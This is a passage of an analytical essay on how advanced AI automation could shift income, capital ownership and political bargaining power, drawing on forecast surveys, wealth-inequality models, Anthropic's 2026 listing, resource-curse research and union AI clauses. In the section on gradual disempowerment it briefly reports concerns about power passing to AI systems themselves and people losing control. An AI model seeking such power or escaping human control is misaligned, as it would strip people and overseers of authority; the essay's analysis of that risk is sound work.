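| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The economists' 14 percent estimate covers only rapid progress by 2030, and machines could reach the same ability later. One economist expected all three scenarios to reach the rapid level by 2050. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for an older study, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They found a median estimate of 2047 for AI outperforming people at every task, but warned that AI researchers may not be skilled forecasters.

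Expectations may also be rising. In February 2026, a separate panel answered the same question, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. Differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

### The forecasts for a rapid-progress world

The next table shows the median forecasts for 2050, assuming rapid progress by 2030. The second column gives the latest figure respondents had, from 2023 or 2025, and the third gives economists' forecasts that don't assume any scenario.

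| | Starting point | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid | AI experts, rapid | Superforecasters, rapid | Public, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Labor share, nonfarm business | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% | 45.5% | 48.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
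| Median household income | $80,600 | $93,200 | $100,000 | $95,000 | $103,000 | $100,000 |

The groups agree on the direction of every change. AI experts expect the fastest growth and the smallest labor share, yet the lowest median income. Economists attribute roughly half of the fall in labor force participation, about 10 million jobs, to AI and most of the rest to aging. These changes would be large, but most have precedents in the United States. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80 percent of wealth in 1939.

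None of these medians matches the intermediate scenario, because workers still receive 40 to 48 percent of business income. Total pay would still rise. In the economists' rapid case, the economy in 2050 is about 2.3 times its 2025 size. If labor's share of the whole economy fell in proportion to the business figure, total pay would be about 1.9 times its 2025 level, compared with 1.7 times in their overall forecast. Median household income rises by only 24 percent, so either most of the extra pay goes to high earners and a larger population, or the separate forecasts do not fit together well.

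Economists gave several reasons for expecting such modest effects. Earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity because firms had to reorganize around them, and power plants, chips and data centers take years to build. Economists also expect people to move into care and service jobs, whose share of the labor force rises from 46 to 57 percent in the rapid case, while the blue-collar share falls from 13 to 8 percent.

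These reasons are convincing for 2030 but weaker for 2050. By then, robots that repair plumbing faster and more reliably than most people would have existed for 20 years, yet economists expect only 6 percent unemployment and generative AI use in 62 percent of working hours. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently. On the other hand, firms took several decades to adopt electric power, and the scenario does not specify whether customers want a robot to look after their parents.

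The medians also don't show the possible collapse in work. The economists' forecasts for the rapid case, pooled by Karger and colleagues, gave about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be working or seeking work in 2050. A quarter of superforecasters saw at least a one in ten chance that the figure would be 15 percent or lower.

### AI's progress since the survey

AI has improved quickly at office work since the survey closed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring AI by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that AI completes successfully 50% of the time. In August 2025 the longest horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR, which developed the measure, has since reported that the AI abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

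*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. If tenfold growth continued from August 2025, the horizon would pass 40 hours, or five working days, after about 15 months. That would still fall short of the moderate scenario, in which AI completes almost all five-day software jobs.

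The Remote Labor Index is a more direct test of paid work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it uses 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, collected from 358 freelancers. An AI agent succeeds on a project if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026.

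The share of projects on which the best agents matched professionals rose from one in 40 to about one in six within nine months. The index leaves out jobs that require a worker to be present, and its success rate measures quality rather than cost. Freelance projects are also well defined, whereas an employee may have to work out what the task is.

Robots have further to go, and tests of them are newer. Artificial Analysis (2026) has released a research preview of a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a separate controller trained for movement.

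Robots with cameras and simple grippers can be trained to insert a key or spread peanut butter, which is more than one expert interviewed by Scientific American had expected. But people had to guide the robot through each task hundreds of times, so it is still far from a machine that can start work in any home.

Evidence since the survey makes the ability condition more likely to be met for office work. It raises the odds less for physical work, where the tests cover only a few tasks and robot prices also matter. Many respondents expected this pattern, and those who departed from the written scenarios usually assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

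### Where forecasters disagree

Economists disagree more about how AI will affect the economy than about how capable it will be. Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1 percent from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario would happen. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement within a given scenario accounted for 39.7 percent of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.2 percent.

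Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a figure of 5.2 percent for disagreement about AI's capabilities, which overstates the disagreement. Differences between scenarios account for 5.1 percent of the variance in the 2030 growth forecasts, but nearly all of that comes from individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen rather than disagreement among them.

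The survey by Karger and colleagues is good evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's earlier argument that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, but it overstates how much of the disagreement is about economics. Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios in their calculation, so a dispute over which of those two will happen counts as a dispute about economics. Two people who both assume rapid progress by 2030 may still disagree about how far AI will improve by 2050, and the calculation counts that as a dispute about economics too.

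Adoption is therefore probably the most disputed condition. Respondents differed over how quickly firms would use AI, how many new jobs would replace the old ones, and how governments would react. Voters may not leave that decision to firms, since 57 percent of the public in the survey supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14 percent of economists. Such a program could keep many people in paid work even if machines could do everything more cheaply.

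There is much less evidence on ownership and control. One superforecaster put the chance of human extinction at 40 percent if AI reaches general human ability, and one economist put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 10 percent or more. But the median economist gave only a 10 percent chance that growth in the rapid case would be below 1 percent a year in 2050, which implies a low chance of collapse.

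### A rough range for 2050

No survey has asked for the probability of the whole scenario. The table gives low and high estimates of the probability of each condition, which are judgments based on the evidence above. "Nearly all income goes to owners" means that labor's share of income falls below about 20 percent by 2050.

| Condition, if the earlier ones hold | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do nearly all paid work | 50% | 90% |
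| They do it for less than people will accept | 70% | 95% |
| Firms and laws allow it in time | 10% | 70% |
| Scarcity and property rights persist | 80% | 95% |
| People keep control | 60% | 95% |
| All five | 2% | 54% |

The low value for ability is based on the AI researchers' median date of 2047, and the high value assumes that recent progress continues and spreads to robots. For adoption, the low value is based on the economists' rapid-case forecasts, in which three quarters of them expected a labor share of at least 40 percent in 2050. The high value assumes that competition forces firms to switch within about two decades. For control, the low value is based on the forecast of the superforecaster who feared extinction.

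The estimates range from 2 to 54 percent, which is too wide to plan around a single number. Most of that width comes from disagreement about how likely adoption is. If everyone agreed that adoption had a 40 percent chance, the range would shrink to between 7 and 31 percent. Evidence on how quickly firms replace workers once AI can do their jobs well and cheaply would narrow the range much more than better AI benchmarks, which would help only a little.

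## Who owns the capital

If wages shrink to a small part of income, what people own will decide most of what they receive. A group's share of national income is

labor share × its share of all wages + capital share × its share of all capital

Suppose the poorer half of a country earns 25 percent of all wages and owns 2 percent of the capital. When labor's share is 60 percent, this half gets 15.8 percent of national income. When labor's share is 10 percent, it gets 4.3 percent, although it still owns 2 percent of the capital.

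In the United States, wealth is much more unequal than income. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2023 the richest 1 percent of households held 54 percent of listed shares, and the poorer half held 1 percent. If everyone owned the same mix of assets and labor's share of income fell to zero, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini of about 0.75.

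These wealth figures leave out public pensions. City Journal cites research by Sylvain Catherine and colleagues, who found that the wealth shares of the richest Americans have changed little in three decades if Social Security is counted. Social Security makes up about half the wealth of the bottom 90 percent, but payroll taxes fund most of it, so this wealth also depends on wages.

Trammell and Patel expect a Gini well above 0.75, because poorer households own assets that are poor hedges against automation. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A good hedge would gain value as wages fell, but an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Buyers also usually pay for houses out of wages, so a house's price could fall along with its owner's pay. Owning a home protects a family from rising rents, but it brings in no money for food.

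### How the gap could keep growing

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth keeps concentrating until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about a fully automated future.

In the past, saving by the rich raised other people's pay. It could also lower owners' total income. If capital initially earns a third of income and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, doubling capital per worker cuts owners' income by 28 percent. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the same doubling leaves wages unchanged and doubles owners' income.

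Without that correction, inequality would still level off if everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no unexpected losses. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini of about 0.95 in that case. They expect it to go higher for these reasons:

- *Saving.* The rich have historically saved a larger fraction of their income. Whatever the cause, families that persistently save more end up with most of the capital.
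- *Returns.* Some investments have fixed costs, such as researching a company before buying a stake. Spending $2 million on research costs a $1 billion fund 0.2 percent of its money and a $10 million fund 20 percent.
- *Private companies.* New firms often grow fastest while only founders, early employees and large investors own them. The share of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent recently. More of a firm's value now lies in technology it keeps secret, which small investors cannot judge.
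- *Inheritance.* Today a newcomer with a good idea can overtake an heir, but that would end if AI systems did the work of entrepreneurs, because those systems would belong to people who already had capital. Children's wealth would depend on how much their parents had and how much of it they passed on.

American rules mostly limit private share sales to people who earn more than $200,000 a year or have more than $1 million, not counting their home, according to *Pre-IPO Private Market Access*, an anonymous guide for investors.

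Two hypothetical families live in a fully automated economy. The Bells start with $1 million and save 60 percent of their investment income, while the Moores start with $100,000 and save 20 percent. The table shows the ratio of the Bells' wealth to the Moores'.

| Case | At the start | After 30 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both save 20% and earn 7% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The Bells save more | 10 | 23 | 51 |
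| The Bells save more and earn 10% | 10 | 38 | 143 |

In the last case, the Bells have $33 million after 60 years. The Moores have $230,000, which pays them $16,000 a year. If each generation has three children and passes everything on after 30 years, each Bell grandchild inherits about $3.7 million and each Moore grandchild about $26,000.

Wages would change this a great deal. If each family also earned $60,000 a year from work, their starting incomes would be $160,000 and $67,000 instead of $100,000 and $7,000. A Moore who lost everything would never recover without wages, but could rebuild the original $100,000 in about 17 years by saving a tenth of that pay.

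### Objections to the argument

The case against Piketty's account of the past is strong. His account requires machines to have replaced labor easily for centuries, but most estimates show that they did not. Trammell and Patel add that capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent, and that countries with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labor, as one would expect if labor were the scarce input.

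Piketty's main evidence is that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century and that capital's share of income was also lower. But governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, and Rognlie found that the pattern reverses after accounting for depreciation, changes in relative prices, and housing. Rognlie also argued that concentration partly corrects itself because returns fall. The economist Brad DeLong wrote in Project Syndicate that Rognlie might be right about this.

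The forecast is easier to dispute. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share could rise to 70 or 80 percent. But he argues that accumulation can push it toward 100 percent only if the return on capital stays above what savers demand, however much capital there is. Rapid progress makes that harder by making old equipment obsolete. If a chip loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent for waiting, it has to earn 33 percent a year to be worth buying. Once the return on new machines falls below that, people stop adding to the capital stock.

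This is a good objection to the claim that owners would eventually receive everything, but income could still be very unequal. With a capital share of 80 percent, the poorer half in the first example would get 6.6 percent of national income. In Albrecht's basic model, all savers are equally patient, so it can't be used to test what happens when some families save much more than others.

Other critics doubt that today's owners would keep their property. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the analyst Ben Thompson thinks it is contradictory to assume that AI does everything while property law stays the same. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay expects AI systems to end up owning the capital because they will understand new kinds of investment better than people do. Each outcome would break either the scarcity and ownership condition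 or the control condition from the previous section.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that differ in both skill and savings. Automation creates profits by reducing the work that firms pay people to do, and part of those profits goes to households in proportion to their wealth. Bayraktar compares two scenarios with an economy that has no automation:

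- *Adverse.* Low-skilled workers lose much of their work and find it harder to gain skills, equipment becomes obsolete quickly, and few people own the gains. Total consumption and capital end up lower.
- *Favorable.* Productivity grows more, less equipment becomes obsolete, and ownership is broader. Output, consumption and capital all end up higher.

By his rough indicators, the United States is now near the boundary between the two.

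Low-skilled households without savings fare much worse than others. Under the adverse settings, with automation at about half its maximum, such a household's paid work falls by 80 percent. If the amount of capital stayed the same, the wage rate would rise by about 27 percent, so the household's pay would fall by about three quarters, while a high-skilled worker's pay would rise by half. Bayraktar describes these settings as a stress test. The scenarios differ in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of ownership.

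### Anthropic's stock market listing

In December 2025 Trammell and Patel used Elon Musk's company xAI to show how private markets shut out small savers: the sultan of Oman could buy a stake, but an American could not hold one directly in a workplace retirement account. The example went out of date after xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Anthropic followed in November with a record $81 billion offering, while OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*).

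Small savers still missed most of the growth. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, according to *Anthropic raises 13B Series F at 183B post money valuation* (2025) by GIC, Singapore's state investment fund. Fourteen months later, at the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to employees and others. That was eight times as much, although part of the increase was money from new investors. Employees held options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026).

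Access to the offering was uneven. Bercea, in *Anthropic IPO*, reports from the prospectus that small investors received less than 20 percent of the shares on sale. Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026) puts their portion at about 15 percent, or about 0.8 percent of the company. About 1,200 institutions applied for shares and more than half received none, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026), although the broker Robinhood said every customer who wanted shares got at least one. Seven companies, including Google and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the offer price in a private sale.

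Anthropic's shares closed 17.1 percent above the offer price on their first day of trading. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*, describes this gain as a windfall for large institutions and favored small investors. Most of it had disappeared by the end of the next day. Anyone with a suitable brokerage account can now buy the shares at the market price.

Trammell and Patel predict that companies will have less reason to list publicly as wealth concentrates, because most people will have little to invest. The 2026 listings are evidence against this for now. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion, mostly on computing, which gives it a strong reason to raise money from the public. Small savers can therefore invest in AI companies, but later and at a higher price than private investors.

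Buying shares did not give them control, however. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, describes a structure that separates profits from votes:

| Holder | Claim on profits | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| The seven co-founders' joint company, through one special share | None from that share | 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect three of seven directors |
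| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects the other four directors |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners, through nonvoting shares | Yes | No vote on general matters |

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent, and both have other rights under contracts with the company. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the co-founders can do this without losing the controlling vote. Giving ordinary shares to more people would spread the profits more widely without changing who runs the company.

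### Countries with workers but little capital

Differences in ownership also matter between countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers and few machines, so imported equipment and know-how raised their output a great deal. Suppose one country has a tenth as much capital per worker as another, and both have the same technology, a capital share of one third and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1. An extra machine then adds 4.6 times as much output in the poorer country as in the richer one, which gives investors a strong reason to build there.

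According to Trammell and Patel, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021) argued that this advantage disappears when capital can easily replace labor. A robot factory produces as much in a country with few workers as in one with many. Incomes per person then stay roughly proportional to the capital each country started with. Suppose one country has $200,000 of capital per person and another has $20,000, and both earn 10 percent a year on their capital and save half of that income. After 30 years, both have 4.3 times as much capital. The richer country is still ten times as rich, but the gap has grown from $180,000 to $778,000 per person.

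Natural resources could help some countries. American firms are building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But resources earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own much of poor countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's.

A country can also buy a share of the automated economy abroad. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, helped lead Anthropic's private fundraising in May 2026, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. Few poor countries have such funds. Outside the United States, Anthropic offered its new shares to the public only in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and some other European countries.

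Poor countries could keep catching up for some time after rich ones automate, because machines take longest to undercut workers where wages are lowest. Their export industries must compete with robots sooner, since factories in rich countries will use them long before they become cheaper than local workers in poor countries.

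## Who keeps bargaining power when work is not needed

Voters could change who receives the income from capital. In the last section's example, a government could tax the Bells and pay the Moores. Whether it would do so depends on how much power people without capital keep over governments and companies that no longer need their work.

| Source of power | Why it works now | What happens when labor loses value |
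|---|---|---|
| Withholding work | A strike stops production | Machines keep producing |
| Paying taxes | Governments live largely on what people earn and spend | Most revenue comes from a few owners |
| Serving in the army or police | Rulers need recruits, who can refuse orders | Drones and AI surveillance need few people |
| Buying goods | Firms make what most people can pay for | Firms follow the owners' spending, unless transfers replace wages |
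| Voting | Each adult has one vote, rich or poor | The vote remains, but a government loses less by ignoring it |
| Protest and disruption | Crowds can halt a city, and rulers fear revolt | Crowds do less economic damage, and AI helps police them |

People influence governments deliberately by voting and protesting. Their work, taxes and military service also give them influence without their trying, because a government that depends on them has reason to keep them healthy and educated. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this unplanned influence may matter more than elections. Such influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

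### The argument that democracy rests on economic need

Trammell and Patel describe a common argument, which they trace to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In this argument, industrialization gave economic power to a mass of workers who could easily organize, and political power followed. If AI takes away workers' economic power, democracy will disappear too.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated security forces would weaken two checks on governments. A government can't badly mistreat the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse an order. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised ministers and predicted protests. Companies could spend their profits from automation on shaping policy, which would let them automate more. Kulveit and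 colleagues worry most about power passing to the AI systems themselves. In the intermediate scenario people still control the machines, so the same process would move power to the few people who own or command them.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. A government funded by oil has less reason to build schools, because better-educated citizens don't bring it more revenue. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, since it doesn't run out and can replace the soldiers and officials that rulers of oil states still need. Their warning sign is a change in where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 percent of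 Saudi Arabia's.

These arguments explain well why a government would have less reason to serve its people, but less well why voters who can still dismiss that government would let it stop serving them.

### Power through disruption

Trammell and Patel reply that power can come from being necessary for production or from being "sufficient for destruction." People whose work is worthless might still cause enough trouble to demand a say. They compare this to fitness, which used to come from physical work and now comes from going to the gym. They also expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to reward hard work and voters see inherited capital as less deserved than pay. They accept that a ruler with a robot army could suppress a revolution without any popular support.

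In the model of democracy in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), the poor have power because they can revolt, whether or not the rich need their work. The rich could buy them off, but would stop paying once the danger passed. Giving the poor the vote makes a promise to keep paying believable, because the poor can then set taxes themselves.

Suppose 80 poor people have incomes of 50 each and 20 rich people have 300 each. Taxes can't exceed 40 percent, because above that rate people would switch to work the government can't tax. A revolution would destroy half the economy and leave the rest to the poor.

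| Outcome | Yearly income of a poor person |
|---|---|
| No redistribution | 50 |
| Revolution | 62.5 |
| Democracy, with a 40 percent tax shared equally | 70 |

The poor would rebel if they got nothing, but they prefer democracy to rebelling. Suppose the rich keep power and pay the poor only in years when a revolt is possible. If that is one year in ten, and people value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, the promise of these payments is worth about 54 a year to the poor, which is too little to prevent a revolution, so the rich have to extend the vote. If a revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, the promise is worth about 68, and the rich can keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist movement in Europe, got a welfare state before it got a real democracy.

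Automation would change this example in two ways. If robots guarded the rich so well that a revolt would win the poor less than 40 percent of the economy, the poor would gain nothing by rebelling, and the rich would not have to offer them anything. But if wages collapsed and a poor person's income fell to 10 while output stayed the same, the poor would gain by rebelling even if they won just 8 percent. Poverty makes people more willing to rebel, but the model leaves out how automated armies make them less able to, because it assumes that every attempted revolution succeeds.

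Destructive power is also a poor substitute for a strike. A union can call off a strike when it gets a deal, but nobody can make a deal on behalf of everyone able to build a biological weapon. A government facing that threat would probably choose more surveillance over higher benefits.

### How the vote spread

In Britain, the reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884 came after unrest. The 1832 reform followed the Swing Riots of 1830 and raised the electorate to 813,000, leaving about 23 million people without a vote. Parliament rejected further reform in the calm 1850s. After an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park in 1866, it passed the 1867 reform, which increased the electorate from 1.4 to 2.52 million. The 1884 act doubled it. Sweden and Germany became full democracies amid the turmoil at the end of the First World War. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands reformed after revolutions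 elsewhere in 1848, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue against other explanations for extending the vote. If Enlightenment ideas persuaded the elites, it is hard to see why reform came so much later in Germany and Sweden. If politicians wanted new voters' support, the Conservatives misjudged in 1867, because they lost the next election. These objections are reasonable, but unrest was so common in nineteenth-century Europe that a historian could find some before almost any reform.

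Women's suffrage is an important exception. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute it mostly to changing values, since the suffragettes posed no serious threat of revolution. They explain the difference by noting that women's votes had little effect on redistribution between rich and poor. Even so, roughly half the adult population gained political power without being able to take it by force.

Reform in Britain led to more sharing. The proportion of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, although the First World War also affected taxes during that period.

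### Conscription and taxes on the rich

In *Taxing the Rich* (2015), Scheve and Stasavage collected top income tax rates for 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. They found that mobilizing a mass army raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, but found no evidence that extending the vote raised it. The average top rate rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920 in countries that mobilized for the First World War, and from 10 to 17 percent in other countries (*Taxation as Compensation*, New Rambler Review).

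The British figures show who paid. The table gives total taxes as a percentage of income.

| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 90.7% |

Scheve and Stasavage think countries taxed the rich out of fairness. When the state forces poor men to risk their lives, people want it to ask something comparable of the rich. Canada announced conscription in May 1917 and introduced an income tax in July, after unions had called for the "conscription of wealth." The need for money is a weaker explanation, because the countries most desperate for money were not the ones that taxed the rich most.

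Voting still mattered because it made these demands effective. In one version of Scheve and Stasavage's analysis, mobilization raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by 1 point elsewhere. In another version, the increases were 16 and 11 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. In the intermediate scenario, elites would have more resources than ever. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* reports that countries where the war had badly damaged factories and other capital raised these taxes much less, because they worried about rebuilding.

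Military service had already lost much of this effect before modern AI. Railroads made mass armies possible, and precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. Voters could argue that the rich owe them something for another reason, such as public subsidies to AI companies. But Scheve and Stasavage warn that such arguments "cannot be invented out of thin air," and funding a subsidy gives voters a much weaker claim than losing a son in war.

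### States that live on oil

Oil states are the closest existing example of governments that don't need their people's work. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) looked at 114 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960 or, if later, in their first year of independence. None with high oil and gas income has successfully become democratic since 1960. Ross also cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies that found oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Most of this research suggests that oil keeps dictatorships in power, with weaker evidence that it destroys existing democracies.

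Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disagreed, arguing that earlier studies confused the effect of oil with other lasting differences between countries, such as history. They therefore followed each country over time, with data going back as far as 1800. They found that relying more on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and many of their estimates suggested that it made them more democratic.

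Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and found that the link between oil and democratization depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The gap was fivefold when only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person were counted as producers.

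Their explanation is that governments began to receive the oil profits in the 1970s. Until then, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the oil fields or renegotiated the contracts, and rulers could afford to keep taxes low, spend generously and pay for loyal armies.

The process also seems to work in reverse, with countries becoming more democratic as their oil production declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Fifteen years later, their scores on a 100-point democracy scale had risen an average of 9 points relative to the general trend among the countries studied. The rise was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980 and 20 for the larger producers among them, though there were only six of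 those. Government revenue fell, and pro-democracy protests increased. Democracy scores had not been rising before the peak, which makes it more likely that the loss of oil money caused the change. Even so, these countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

Haber and Menaldo are right that oil itself doesn't prevent democracy, but later evidence shows that a government with its own source of wealth is harder to democratize. So far, private companies collect most of the profits from AI, but a government that owned those companies, or got most of its revenue from taxing a few of them, would have something like an oil state's finances.

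Norway avoided this problem because it was already a democracy. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a critical press. Voters could make sure the money benefited them, including through the national investment fund. Norway also still needs its taxpayers, since oil provides only about 30 percent of state revenue. Its example is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a democracy where hardly anyone earns a taxable wage.

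The Gulf monarchies share their wealth without sharing political power. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two dictatorships with similar resource income per person. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to an organized movement that wanted to overthrow Oman's rulers. Across oil-rich countries, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher in the 15 years after such a threat began than in oil states without one. Separatist movements had no such effect, and neither did threats to rulers in countries without oil, where rulers had less money to spend on both soldiers and schools.

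The best evidence for Trammell and Patel's view is that rulers who didn't need people's work still paid to keep them quiet. But those rulers were responding to organized movements, and they gave people schools and clinics instead of votes. Drago and Laine doubt that such movements would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect threats early and use drones against an uprising. They also think rulers could take the benefits back later. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare systems to last longer, because cutting them gives opponents an issue to organize around.

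### Unions and AI clauses

Unions are using the bargaining power they still have to put limits on AI into contracts:

- *Actors.* Members of the American screen actors' union approved a four-year contract with more AI protections in June 2026, with 91 percent in favor, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).
- *University staff.* A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University bars layoffs in union jobs "as a direct result" of generative AI, according to a toolkit from the teachers' union AFT (2026).
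- *Health workers.* Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company, agreed with a group of unions to give workers a say in decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* (2026).
- *Booksellers.* A three-year contract at a Washington bookshop allows AI to improve people's work but not to replace them. It covers seven people, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026).

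Other unions are still negotiating. Faculty and staff at the University of Pittsburgh want protection against AI teachers and evaluators (Franklin, *Professor Claude?*, 2026). Public-sector unions in Ontario have asked for similar terms, but an arbitration ruling shows employers are resisting (Canadian HR Reporter, *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table*, 2026).

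The wording of these clauses determines how much they protect workers. An employer that may not lay people off "as a direct result" of AI could still lay them off and blame a budget cut, or leave jobs empty when people retire. A clause also can't protect workers if a competitor without a union automates and takes their employer's customers.

The clauses are only as strong as the strike threat behind them. Suppose a firm earns 100 a day, pays 40 in wages and 50 in other costs, and keeps 10. A strike that stops all work turns that profit into a loss of 50. If machines could do 80 percent of the work for an extra 5 a day, the firm would make 25 a day during a strike, more than the 10 it normally makes. Strikes lose their force at about the point where the employer would prefer to have no workers, so unions have to win protections before then. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective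 bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues for stronger bargaining rights so that workers can balance their employers' power as AI spreads.

### The owners of compute

Companies that control compute could gain the leverage that strikers lose. If hospitals, banks and tax offices all ran on one company's AI, that company could threaten to withdraw it or raise the price. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to collect income from the whole economy by selling every other firm the AI that replaces its workers.

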